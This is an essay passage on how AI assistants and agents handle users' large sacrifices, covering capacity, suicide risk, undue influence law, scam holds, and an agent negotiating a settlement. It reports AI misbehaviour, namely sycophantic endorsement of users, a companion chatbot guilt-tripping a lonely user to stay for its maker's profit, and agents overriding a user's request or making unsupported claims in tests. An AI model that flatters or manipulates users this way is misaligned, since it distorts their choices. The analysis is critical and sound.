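Manir and Oates had a small model write several answers to each message and then picked the one with the highest U, which raised the average U from 0.16 to 0.41. That gain is less impressive than it looks because they used U both to choose the answers and to evaluate them. One human rater preferred the selected answers in 14 of 24 comparisons. Manir and Oates also trained a program to estimate how vulnerable each user was, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. But they gave the program a structured description of the user's goals, stresses and vulnerability, which a real assistant wouldn't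 have.

Neither study had models judge capacity or suicide risk. To test whether a model can judge capacity, a developer would have to compare its judgments with those of clinicians who had interviewed the same people. The test would also have to include many people who were making large sacrifices and were able to decide.

### What a flag can justify

Suppose 1,000 users tell an assistant that they plan a large sacrifice, and 50 of them lack capacity. The assistant's check catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. These figures are invented and fairly generous to the assistant.

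| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack capacity | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Have capacity | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check correctly identifies 80 percent of the people who lack capacity and 90 percent of those who have it. But of the 135 people it flags, only 40, about 30 percent, lack capacity. The other 95 are capable users flagged by mistake, because capable users outnumber the others by 19 to 1. In a psychiatric ward like the one in London, where about 44 percent of patients lacked capacity, about 86 percent of the people flagged by the same check would lack capacity. A developer who tested it only on such patients would badly overestimate how well it worked for the public.

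A 30 percent chance of incapacity falls well short of the English standard of more likely than not, so the assistant can't treat a flagged user as incapable. If it refused all 135, it would obstruct 95 capable people to protect 40. That would be worthwhile only if protecting one incapable person did at least 2.4 times as much good as obstructing one capable person did harm, including the recipient's loss. Overriding the choices or writing to the users' families would be even harder to defend, since it would take a private decision away from 95 people able to make it.

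The flag can justify smaller steps. The assistant could explain the plan again more simply, ask the user to describe what would happen afterward, or suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. If each person takes a minute to answer a question, the whole group spends 135 minutes in total, and the assistant reaches 40 people who may need help. If the transfer is irreversible and waiting does no harm, the assistant could also suggest waiting a day.

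A second check could help if it were independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would again flag 32 of the 40 people who lack capacity, but only 9 or 10 of the 95 who have it, so about 77 percent of the people flagged twice would lack capacity. But another reading by the same model wouldn't be independent. Evidence from outside the model's own impressions is much more useful. If Daniel mentions that a court has appointed someone to manage his money because he can't, his agent should decline to send the offer and tell him to involve that person.

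The check also misses ten people who lack capacity. If Daniel's sister later asks for proof that he knew what he was doing, the assistant shouldn't certify that he did based on a chat.

### Depression and a person's sense of their own worth

The capacity to decide is especially hard to assess in depressed people because they usually understand the facts. Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on depression and capacity. In one, Grisso and Appelbaum tested 92 people in the hospital with major depression. Five had impaired understanding, seven had impaired reasoning and eleven had impaired appreciation, but 70 of the 92 had none of these problems. Another study, which used the MacCAT-T to guide a clinical judgment, found that 31 percent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. So a diagnosis of depression doesn't establish whether someone can decide, even if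 they are ill enough to be in the hospital.

The reasons depressed people give can sound sensible. Appelbaum and the psychiatrist Loren Roth warned that depression "masquerades as, 'Just the way I would think if it happened to me'". A person who feels worthless may believe that she deserves to suffer. A person without hope may be so certain that life won't improve that no evidence changes her mind. She can repeat every fact about her situation and still not appreciate that her life is worth protecting.

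Carl Elliott thinks a severely depressed person may appreciate a risk but not care about it. He argues that people can't be accountable for accepting a risk unless they have at least a minimal concern for their own welfare. Hindmarch and colleagues question how this lack of concern differs from low self-esteem, which is common and doesn't by itself take away the capacity to decide.

Maya can easily meet Elliott's condition, even though her sacrifice is large. She thinks losing a kidney is bad for her and accepts it because someone else needs one. If the patient found another donor, she would be relieved to avoid the surgery. A different user might say that she doesn't care whether she survives the operation. An assistant should ask that user how she is feeling, just as it should if she said the same about a dangerous climb. Her remark is evidence about her state of mind regardless of the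 size of the gift, though it doesn't prove incapacity.

A standard interview such as the MacCAT-T may miss the problem. Grisso and Appelbaum acknowledged difficulty measuring appreciation in depression. In a study of 40 severely depressed patients awaiting electroconvulsive therapy, none scored below the middle of the appreciation scale. Yet in another group of 96 patients referred for the same treatment, doctors judged that about 22 percent couldn't consent. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the scale is at fault. An assistant that gave Tom the MacCAT-T and found his answers adequate would have learned very little about whether he was safe.

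### Tom's request

Tom says that his family would be better off without him. In *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (2010), the psychologists Kimberly Van Orden, Thomas Joiner and colleagues call this belief perceived burdensomeness. People who have it think they are a liability to others and often hate themselves for it. The psychologists argue that a person is most likely to want to die when this belief combines with a feeling of not belonging and with hopelessness about either changing.

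The burden is *perceived* because the person may be badly wrong about it. Tom may count his medical bills and the arguments he has caused but leave out how much his children would miss him. Like Maya, he expects to lose something so that other people will gain. But a hospital can confirm that a patient needs Maya's kidney, while the gain to Tom's family may exist only in a belief caused by depression. An assistant that praised his generosity would be agreeing that his family would be better off if he died.

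The assistant should start by telling him that what he said about his family worries it and asking directly whether he is thinking about suicide, not by helping him decide who gets his guitar. If he is, or if he avoids the question, it should encourage him to contact another person now. He could call or text 988 in the United States or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, and ask a friend or relative to come and stay with him. If he is in immediate danger, he needs the emergency services. The assistant can help him write a short message to his sister saying that he isn't safe alone tonight. It shouldn't just paste in a phone number and end the conversation. It also shouldn't argue with him about the family's finances, because whether he should live doesn't depend on them.

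The assistant doesn't have to decide whether Tom has capacity before asking if he is in danger. Suppose only one in twenty people who wrote what he wrote were in danger. Asking all twenty would cause nineteen of them a moment's awkwardness, and none would lose anything important if their belongings stayed where they were for a while. A one-in-twenty chance would be far too low to justify refusing Daniel's settlement. Contacting someone without Tom's agreement is more serious and requires clearer signs of immediate danger than his first message gave. A company that builds a feature that does this should tell users about it beforehand.

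Tom may reply that he is moving to a smaller apartment and was making a bad joke. If the rest of what he says fits that, the assistant can help him with the move. But if he denies thinking about suicide and then repeats that his family would be happier without him, the assistant should keep talking with him about that and about who could be with him today, and should not help with the list of belongings.

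## Is the choice free from pressure and deceit, including the assistant's own?

Daniel could understand every detail of his offer and still be making it because he is afraid of his sister, or because she falsely told him that their father wanted her to have the house. English courts have dealt with gifts like this for more than two centuries, usually long afterward and without witnesses, so they have had to work out when to suspect pressure.

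### When the law suspects a gift

In the leading case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for debts owed by her husband or his company, and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature.

Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, described two kinds of undue influence. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other can occur without a threat, when someone trusted to look after another person's affairs puts his own interests first. For both kinds, the court asks "how the intention was produced". A woman may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence, so a test of her capacity wouldn't reveal that influence.

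A court can normally infer undue influence if the giver proves two things. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, typically over money, or that the person gained control over her in some other way. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation because the relationship doesn't readily account for it. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely, and if it can't, she wins. Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence.

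The second fact comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), about a woman who joined a religious order and gave it almost everything she owned. The judge said that if a gift is too large to explain by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives", the recipient has to justify it. Lord Nicholls kept this threshold because without it every birthday present from a child to a parent would be suspect. The explanation also has to be stronger when the giver loses more.

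The size of a gift alone therefore doesn't raise the presumption. Maya's kidney is worth far more than most gifts, but a stranger on a waiting list has no influence over her. Daniel's offer would look suspicious if his sister had run his finances since his divorce and drafted the settlement. If he manages his own money and she hasn't asked for anything, the offer is only generous.

The recipient of a gift can lose in court even if nobody proves that she did anything wrong. Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) describes a mother who gave her daughter and son-in-law money for a house, which they registered in their own names. The transfer wiped out gifts the mother had left to her sons and others in her will. The daughter also held her mother's power of attorney. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against her sons,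 but the daughter still lost because she couldn't rebut the presumption of undue influence.

### Advice without approval

Independent advice is one way to show that a person acted freely. The House of Lords set out the minimum a solicitor should cover with a wife who is guaranteeing her husband's debts. The solicitor has to explain what the documents do and how serious the risk is, including how much she could owe and whether the couple could pay it from anything besides the house. He has to tell her that the decision is hers alone. Then he should ask whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate better terms. They should meet in person, without her husband, and the solicitor should avoid technical language.

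A lower court had said that a solicitor should refuse to act unless he was satisfied that the wife was free of improper influence. Lord Nicholls rejected this because competent adults are entitled to make financially unwise decisions for their own reasons. A solicitor who thinks the deal is bad for her should tell her why, but he cannot veto it. He should stop acting only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

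Lord Nicholls also refused to make banks investigate marriages. He thought questioning every wife would be "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive", and that many wives would be outraged. Instead, a bank has to take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, whether or not anything looks wrong. It writes to her directly, asks her to choose a solicitor, sends that solicitor the figures and waits for written confirmation that he has advised her. Some husbands will still pressure or deceive their wives into signing. Lord Nicholls accepted this because he thought only a complete ban on such guarantees would prevent it.

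This compromise suits an assistant with millions of users better than trying to detect pressure from the tone of their messages. The developer could choose a simple trigger, such as a large, irreversible transfer to someone who helped arrange it. Daniel would have no reason to feel accused, because everyone who met the condition would get the same short explanation, including a plain statement that they could say no.

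But the assistant can't replace the solicitor or a kidney donor's advocate. It doesn't know whether Daniel's sister is reading over his shoulder, or even typing the messages herself, so it should suggest that he see a solicitor by himself.

### Buying time

People who pressure someone into a decision often try to leave them no time to get advice, so some financial rules allow firms to delay a payment. FINRA, a not-for-profit organization that regulates American brokerage firms, has had such a rule since 2018. *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* says a firm may hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is at least 65, or who has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must start reviewing the facts immediately. Within two business days, it must also tell the customer and any trusted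 contact (a person the customer has named for the firm to call), unless it suspects that contact of the exploitation.

The rule permits holds but doesn't require them. It defines exploitation to include getting control of someone's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence". A broker therefore can't use it to stop a 70-year-old from giving his savings to his church just because the broker thinks he will regret it.

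| Rule | Whom it covers | Longest delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokerage customers 65 or older, or with such an impairment | 15 business days, then 10 more if the firm's review supports its suspicion, then 30 more if it has told the authorities | In force |
| Extension of Rule 2165 | The same customers | 145 business days | Proposed August 2026 |
| FINRA Rule 2166 | Brokerage customers of any age, if the firm reasonably believes there is fraud | 10 business days | Proposed August 2026 |
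| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Mutual fund investors 65 or older, or with such an impairment | 15 business days, then 10 more, or longer with approval from a court or state regulator | Passed by Congress in November 2026 |
| Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 | People making bank transfers within the UK | Until the end of the fourth business day after the order | In force since October 2024 |

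The British rule covers customers of any age. To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect that someone other than the customer is acting fraudulently or dishonestly. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police, and it normally has to tell the customer why the payment is late.

Legislators are responding to growing losses. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reports that Americans aged 60 and older told the FBI they had lost more than $7.7 billion in 2025, up 59 percent in a year. The Federal Trade Commission counted $384 million that older adults lost to romance scams. Many victims never report their losses, so the real totals are probably higher.

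There is much less evidence that holds reduce these losses. In a 2020 review of its rules for protecting older investors, FINRA called its measures "helpful and effective tools", but it based that judgment on feedback from interested parties. A study of how well the rule works would have to compare similar customers at firms that do and don't use holds, and count the genuine gifts that holds delayed.

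Holds can also last too long. Under the extension FINRA (2026) proposed, a customer could wait 29 weeks for her own money. FINRA wants the extra time because state investigators often haven't finished when the current 55 days run out (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, 2026). The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short delays but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts (InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, 2026). A few days' delay gives a customer time to learn something and reconsider. After seven months, her friend's emergency will be over, and the firm will in effect have made the decision for her.

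### Elena's savings

Elena asks her AI agent to send $40,000, all her savings, to a man she met online four months ago. He says he needs an operation. Rule 2165 wouldn't protect her if she were 50 and in good health, and it doesn't apply to bank accounts. Her agent may therefore be the only one who can ask about him before the money is sent.

AltsWire's *FINRA proposes changes to combat fraud and protect senior investors* identifies "urgency and isolation" as tactics that swindlers use on people of all ages. The table shows how these and other signs might appear in Elena's account.

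| What Elena says | Why it matters | What she or the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| "His camera never works." | The man in the photographs may not be the one writing | Whether the photographs appear online under another name |
| "He needs it by tonight." | She has no time to ask anyone | Whether the hospital has set that deadline |
| "He'd rather I didn't tell my daughter." | Nobody else can question the story | Whether she would tell one friend |
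| "He wants it in cryptocurrency." | She probably couldn't get it back | Whether he would let her pay the hospital instead |
| "He told me what to say if the bank calls." | An honest borrower has no need for her to lie | Nothing more, because this alone is a reason to stop |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A camera may be broken, and a proud man may not want his illness discussed. At the same time, FINRA warns that criminals' use of AI makes scams harder to recognize, so even a convincing video call is weaker evidence than it used to be.

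The agent should therefore look for evidence that would be difficult to fake. Suppose it estimates from Elena's account that the chance of fraud is 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. New evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if he is a swindler ÷ chance of it if he is honest)

Another loving message barely changes the odds of fraud, because a swindler and an honest man are about equally likely to send one. Elena would learn much more by offering to pay the hospital directly, through a billing office whose number she looks up herself. Suppose the payment would go through 80 percent of the time with an honest man who has a real bill, and only 1 percent of the time with a swindler. If the hospital finds his account and takes the payment, the odds of fraud fall to 3 × (0.01 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.04, which is less than a 4 percent chance. If the arrangement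 falls through, they rise to 3 × (0.99 ÷ 0.20), or about 15, which is a 94 percent chance. These figures are invented, but calling the billing office would plainly be more informative than rereading four months of messages.

By making this check, the agent also respects Elena's reason for giving. She wants a sick man to have his operation, and paying the hospital achieves that if he exists. The agent could write, "I can hold this until noon tomorrow while we ask the hospital how to pay it directly. Shall I draft a message asking him for the account number?" Elena would know how long the delay will last and what could end it sooner, and she wouldn't have to defend her feelings for him.

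If the agent flatly refused, she could still send the money from her phone in two minutes. If the man is a swindler, he may already have warned her that banks and computers will try to keep them apart, and a refusal would seem to prove him right. If he is honest, a refusal would deprive a sick man of help without anyone having checked his story.

If the hospital has no record of him and Elena still wants to send the money, the agent should decline and tell her why. It shouldn't lock her account or secretly write to her daughter. It could contact someone if Elena had named that person in advance for this purpose, as brokerage customers can. Only 42 percent of the American investors in a 2024 survey cited by FINRA said they had named a trusted contact, although about half of those who hadn't were willing to. An assistant that can move money could ask for a name during setup, before the user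 has a reason to resent the question.

The man may also turn out to be real, ill and manipulative. Perhaps he stops answering whenever Elena hesitates, and has persuaded her that her friends are jealous. Both facts the House of Lords looked for could then be present, and a hospital receipt wouldn't settle the matter. The agent should tell Elena that she would benefit from an hour talking with someone who gains nothing from the gift. If she has that conversation and still wants to pay for his operation, the agent should send the money.

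### When the assistant does the pushing

The assistant can itself influence what a user gives up. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which openly appeals to evidence and argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. They admit that the boundary can be unclear, for instance when someone states only the facts that favor one side.

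Someone who has been rationally persuaded can explain why she changed her mind. An assistant could test its message by asking whether the message would still persuade the user if it included a description of the assistant's method. "I'm telling you about respite care because you said you were exhausted" passes this test, but "I waited until you were exhausted to mention how lonely your father is" fails it.

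An assistant can also distort a choice just by agreeing with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

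Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

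| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic replies with those who got the critical ones. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label made a significant difference to these two ratings. Participants trusted replies labeled as AI less than those labeled as human, but were swayed just as much by them. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13 percent more inclined to return to that chatbot for similar advice.

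The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It's therefore unclear how much flattery made people less willing to apologize and how much criticism made them more willing. The experiments also measured intentions after a single reply or conversation. When participants drafted a message to the other person, though, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattery.

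Apologizing takes some humility and sometimes effort, but a person may also owe the apology, so these results are about a modest and often obligatory kind of giving. They don't show that sycophantic assistants make people selfish in general. Someone describing a quarrel usually wants to hear that he was right, while Daniel wants to hear that his offer is a good idea. A sycophantic assistant would probably praise the offer too, and so push him further in the direction he was already leaning.

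In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder asked models to decide or advise in 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas between a person's own interests and the good of a group. In dilemmas between a moral rule and a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. In later experiments, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so phrasing a question the opposite way could reverse their advice.

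Cheung and colleagues studied what models answer, while Cheng and colleagues studied what people intend to do after reading a reply. A model can recommend sacrifice in a dilemma about strangers and still assure a user that he owes his brother no apology. Several of these tendencies could affect a model's advice to Maya at once. Altruism would push it toward recommending the donation, omission bias toward recommending that she keep her kidney, and sycophancy toward whatever she seemed to want. If she asked "Should I go ahead?" and later "Should I back out?", a model biased toward "no" might say no both times. An assistant could guard against this by privately answering both questions before it replied, and giving her no recommendation if the answers conflicted.

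Both studies used models that AI companies have since replaced. *OMIT the Action* (2026) continues the work on omission bias with a measure meant to give the same result however the question is framed. Neither Cheng's experiments nor Cheung's involved people about to make a large sacrifice. A more direct experiment would randomly assign people considering such a sacrifice, such as prospective kidney donors, so that half talked with an assistant and half read a leaflet containing the same facts. If the groups then decided differently, something other than the facts would have influenced them.

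### Sacrifices for the assistant or its maker

Suppose Elena knows that her friend is a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, rather than a man. She has stopped having dinner with her other friends because she would rather talk to the app. After reading that the company is short of money, she wants to pay it $5,000 so that her companion will "survive".

No swindler has deceived her, but her gift may still fail to do what she intends. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can have welfare. If this one has none, the money benefits only the company. Even if it has some, the company could look after it without her savings, and the chatbot has too much at stake to advise her reliably on whether to pay.

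English law is strict with human advisers in a similar position. The House of Lords explained that in some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts always presume that the adviser had influence, so the client needn't prove that she trusted him. She still has to show that the gift calls for an explanation, which a reasonable fee doesn't. AI assistants aren't on the list, but a companion that has heard Elena's worries every night for a year may well have more influence over her than her solicitor does. A gift of $5,000 would need explaining, while a subscription of $20 a month resembles a fee.

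A rule that an assistant should neither solicit a sacrifice nor gain from one would be a simple safeguard, but it would forbid too much. A charity's chatbot may openly ask for donations, since its users know what it is for. If Maya asks how she could help people with kidney disease, an assistant that mentions living donation is answering her question. Almost any useful conversation also benefits the assistant's company a little, because a satisfied user is more likely to come back, so a literal ban on gaining would stop a paid assistant from helping Maya at all.

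The rule also misses some emotional pressure. A companion that tells Elena "I'll be lonely without you" as she leaves for dinner hasn't asked for money, and it might not count as soliciting a sacrifice. But it is giving her a reason to stay home, and the company profits if she does. The company may not have planned this, because training a model on users' approval could produce such remarks by accident. Cheng and colleagues suggest that repeated use may displace human relationships, though they didn't test this.

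A better, narrower rule would be that an assistant shouldn't encourage a user to give up money, time or relationships for its own benefit or its maker's, and that its maker shouldn't earn more when the user sacrifices more. The second part would rule out a 1 percent commission on gifts that an agent sends, since the maker would earn $400 if the agent sent Elena's $40,000 and nothing if it persuaded her to wait. It would also rule out training a model with rewards for keeping people in conversation after they say they want to leave.

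A developer could check whether a model pressures users to keep chatting by having test users tell it that they are about to leave for dinner with a friend. In half the conversations they would be leaving the chatbot, and in the other half they would be turning off a television program they had been discussing with it. If the model discouraged them more strongly from leaving the chatbot, it would be competing with the friend for their time.

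The narrower rule only prevents the app from arguing for its own side. It doesn't limit how long Elena may talk or require the app to lecture her about friendship. She may find people tiring and prefer the chatbot, and Feinberg would say that her evenings belong to her. A company that discouraged her from relying on its app could be accused of deciding how she should live, but this rule leaves that choice to her. If she mentions that she has canceled dinner again, the app can ask whether she wanted to go, and if she says no, they can carry on talking.

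The assistant should do more than that about the $5,000. It should tell Elena that it isn't asking for the money, and that the money would go to the company with no guarantee of keeping the app running. It should also decline to arrange the payment, as a solicitor should refuse a gift of everything a poor client owns. If she wants to leave the company something in her will, the assistant should suggest that she choose a lawyer with no connection to the company, and leave the drafting to the two of them.

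## When the assistant acts for the user: settlements, gifts and standing instructions

Maya mails her own application and Ruth hands in her own resignation, but Daniel has told his AI agent to send the settlement offer for him. If the agent misreads his instruction, his sister may accept the offer before he notices. Lawyers and brokers have long acted for clients in this way, so the law already covers much of what they owe a client who wants to take less than he could get.

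### What a human agent owes

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit" and comply with the principal's lawful instructions.

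These two duties would conflict in Daniel's case if "benefit" meant his welfare, because a lawyer would be disloyal if she offered his sister $300,000 and disobedient if she refused. The more specific duties of loyalty suggest that "benefit" refers to his aims instead. They forbid an agent to take a benefit from the other side, compete with the principal, or use his property for her own purposes or a third party's, all of which would put someone else's aims ahead of his. Daniel's aim is for his sister to have the money, so a lawyer who carries it out is loyal. One who held out for $200,000 because she thought him foolish would be pursuing her own aim with his inheritance.

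A trustee is often freer than an agent to resist the wishes of the people she serves, because a trust's beneficiaries usually don't control her. Anyone who proposes treating AI assistants as fiduciaries therefore has to say whether they should resemble trustees or agents. Daniel's assistant is much more like an agent, because he gives the orders.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, apply the same idea to settlements. Rule 1.2 requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision whether to settle. Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to give candid advice, which may cover moral, economic and social considerations as well as the law. Daniel's lawyer can tell him that he may need the money when he retires, or that the gift may upset his own children, but she can't veto it.

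If his capacity is diminished, Rule 1.14 requires her to keep the relationship as normal as she reasonably can. She may take protective action, such as consulting his family or asking a court to appoint a guardian, only if she reasonably believes that he has diminished capacity, is at risk of substantial harm and can't adequately act in his own interest. Giving up $100,000 might count as substantial harm, but it doesn't establish the other two conditions. If he is capable and she fundamentally disagrees with him, Rule 1.16 lets her withdraw, with reasonable notice so that he can find another lawyer.

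None of these rules directly governs Daniel's software, because the American Law Institute defines an agent as a person. Developers can still learn from them, because a lawyer also has the power to act in a client's name and may think the client is making a mistake.

### What consumer agents can do

Agents that could carry out Daniel's instruction are now on sale. According to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription now includes Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the app. A Dot can watch an inbox, log in to websites with the user's permission and, in the United States, pay for things, though the user still approves every purchase.

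Meta launched a rival called Muse in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reads email, fills in forms and pays with the user's card. A separate system lets low-risk tasks through and stops to ask the user before anything consequential. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse can also negotiate on users' behalf.

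Approving every purchase might not protect Daniel, because his agent could commit him to giving up $100,000 just by sending an email. The developer has to make sure the agent treats such an email as consequential.

Two of the five household examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* involve getting the user a better deal: looking for a cheaper internet plan and requesting $300 back on a television. An agent trained mainly to find better deals might do badly when a user asks it to accept a worse one.

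### Whose side the agent is on

Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests it should consider. They want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. As Daniel's agent, Claude would offer his sister an extra $100,000 because Daniel wants her to have it. If she replied that she needed $350,000, Claude would tell him but wouldn't argue her case.

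They also distinguish what a user immediately wants from the goal behind it. Daniel wants the agent to send an offer, and his goal may be for his sister to keep their parents' house. Suppose the agent learns from the estate papers that there is an unpaid $20,000 loan on the house. It should tell him, since the offer may no longer be enough, but it shouldn't add the $20,000 on its own. Askell and colleagues similarly say that while fixing one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them.

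### When both sides have agents

Daniel's sister may have an agent too. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when people who share a limited resource each have their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everyone with teams of separate agents that could message one another. They tested up to five models in each setting. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as percentages.

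| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share a queue before a release | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
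| Urgent patients call a full clinic, each one's details arriving over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Groups share a food order or a booking | Final orders that honor one user's special request | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Some of the special requests in the last setting were generous, such as wanting only a side dish or offering to pay more than an even share so that the others paid less. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner, and one of them, Darius, has celiac disease. He tells his agent to order him two gluten-free sides instead of a costlier certified meal, and to "feed the others properly first". Teams of Opus 5 agents made an average of 3.4 changes per run that went against his request, while Sonnet 5 teams averaged 0.4.

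The overall figures combine generous requests with others, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, so they don't show whether agents resist generous requests more than others. Many requests seem to have failed because of timing. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1 percent of cases, compared with 45.5 percent without it, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3 percent, compared with 30.3 percent.

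Daniel's agent should likewise read any new messages from his sister before it commits him. It should also be careful about what her agent tells it. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs in the food and booking setting, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 identified these claims, including its own teams' claims, and nobody checked its labels against human judgments. Still, if the sister's agent writes that she can't manage on less than $320,000, Daniel's agent should ask that agent how it knows.

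These results don't mean the siblings should share one agent. A shared agent would know the lowest amount Daniel would accept while bargaining for his sister. The American Law Institute lets an agent act for both sides of a transaction only if she tells each of them, discloses the facts that would affect their decisions and deals fairly with both. One agent might suit siblings who have already agreed and only need the papers drawn up.

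### Daniel's settlement

Daniel's agent should first make sure it has the right figure. If he wrote "settle for half", he could mean half of the $400,000 estate or half of his own share. Even "$100,000" could mean a fixed sum or a quarter of the estate. If unpaid bills reduce the estate to $360,000, the fixed sum leaves his sister $260,000, while a quarter gives him $90,000 and her $270,000.

The agent also has to know that the user understands what he is giving up. It could write, "You're entitled to $200,000, and this offer gives your sister $100,000 of that. Shall I send it?" If he says yes, he doesn't owe the agent an explanation. The American Law Institute requires agents to disclose important facts before a principal consents to something that would otherwise breach their duty of loyalty. But agents needn't disclose facts the principal has shown he already knows or has said he doesn't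 want to hear.

Next, the agent needs a floor, the least it may accept without checking with him. Suppose he sets it at $80,000. The table shows how the agent could handle his sister's reply.

| His sister's reply | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| "I accept." | Sends Daniel a written agreement to sign |
| "Could you take $90,000?" | Agrees, subject to a signed agreement, and tells Daniel |
| "Could you take $60,000?" | Promises nothing and asks Daniel |
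| "That's too generous. Take $150,000." | Asks Daniel, even though he would get more |
| "Please don't do this." | Passes the message on and waits for his answer |

An agent trained to get good deals would probably accept the $150,000 immediately. But Daniel chose $100,000 because he wanted his sister to have the rest. He may be happy to take more, but he never authorized the agent to decide that for him.

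The agent shouldn't reveal the user's floor early. If his sister knew that he would take $80,000, she would have little reason to agree to $100,000. He wants to help her, but the other $20,000 is also his, and he hasn't decided to give it to her. He can always tell the agent to share the figure. If she asks for his lowest number, the agent can say that it won't discuss other amounts, but it can't say that $100,000 is his limit, because that would be a lie.

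Finally, the agent should pause before the step that binds Daniel. A person can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, but his sister's agent might accept within seconds. To keep a quick acceptance from binding him, the agent can state in the first letter that neither sibling is bound until both have signed a written agreement. It can then send the letter immediately and wait until the signing stage to restate the final terms and ask Daniel to sign. In the meantime, he can see a lawyer and find out whether he has to report the gift for tax purposes.

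Feinberg objected to even small intrusions on a person's sovereignty, but this pause hardly counts as one. Daniel can sign as soon as he has read the terms, and the agent shouldn't ask him again. If a court deadline is near, the agent should ask him its questions that morning, not an hour before the deadline.

### Guessing that the user wants to give

Daniel gave an explicit instruction, but an agent that remembers it might later do more than he asked. OpenAI says Dots learn what matters to users and "find ways to help before you ask". Suppose Daniel's cousin emails to ask for $500 toward a car repair. The agent has a record of the settlement and infers from it that Daniel likes to help his relatives.

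The assistant shouldn't send the money to Daniel's cousin. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has authority to act only if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that he wants her to. Daniel's instruction was only about his sister, so it gives the assistant no reason to believe he wants money sent to his cousin.

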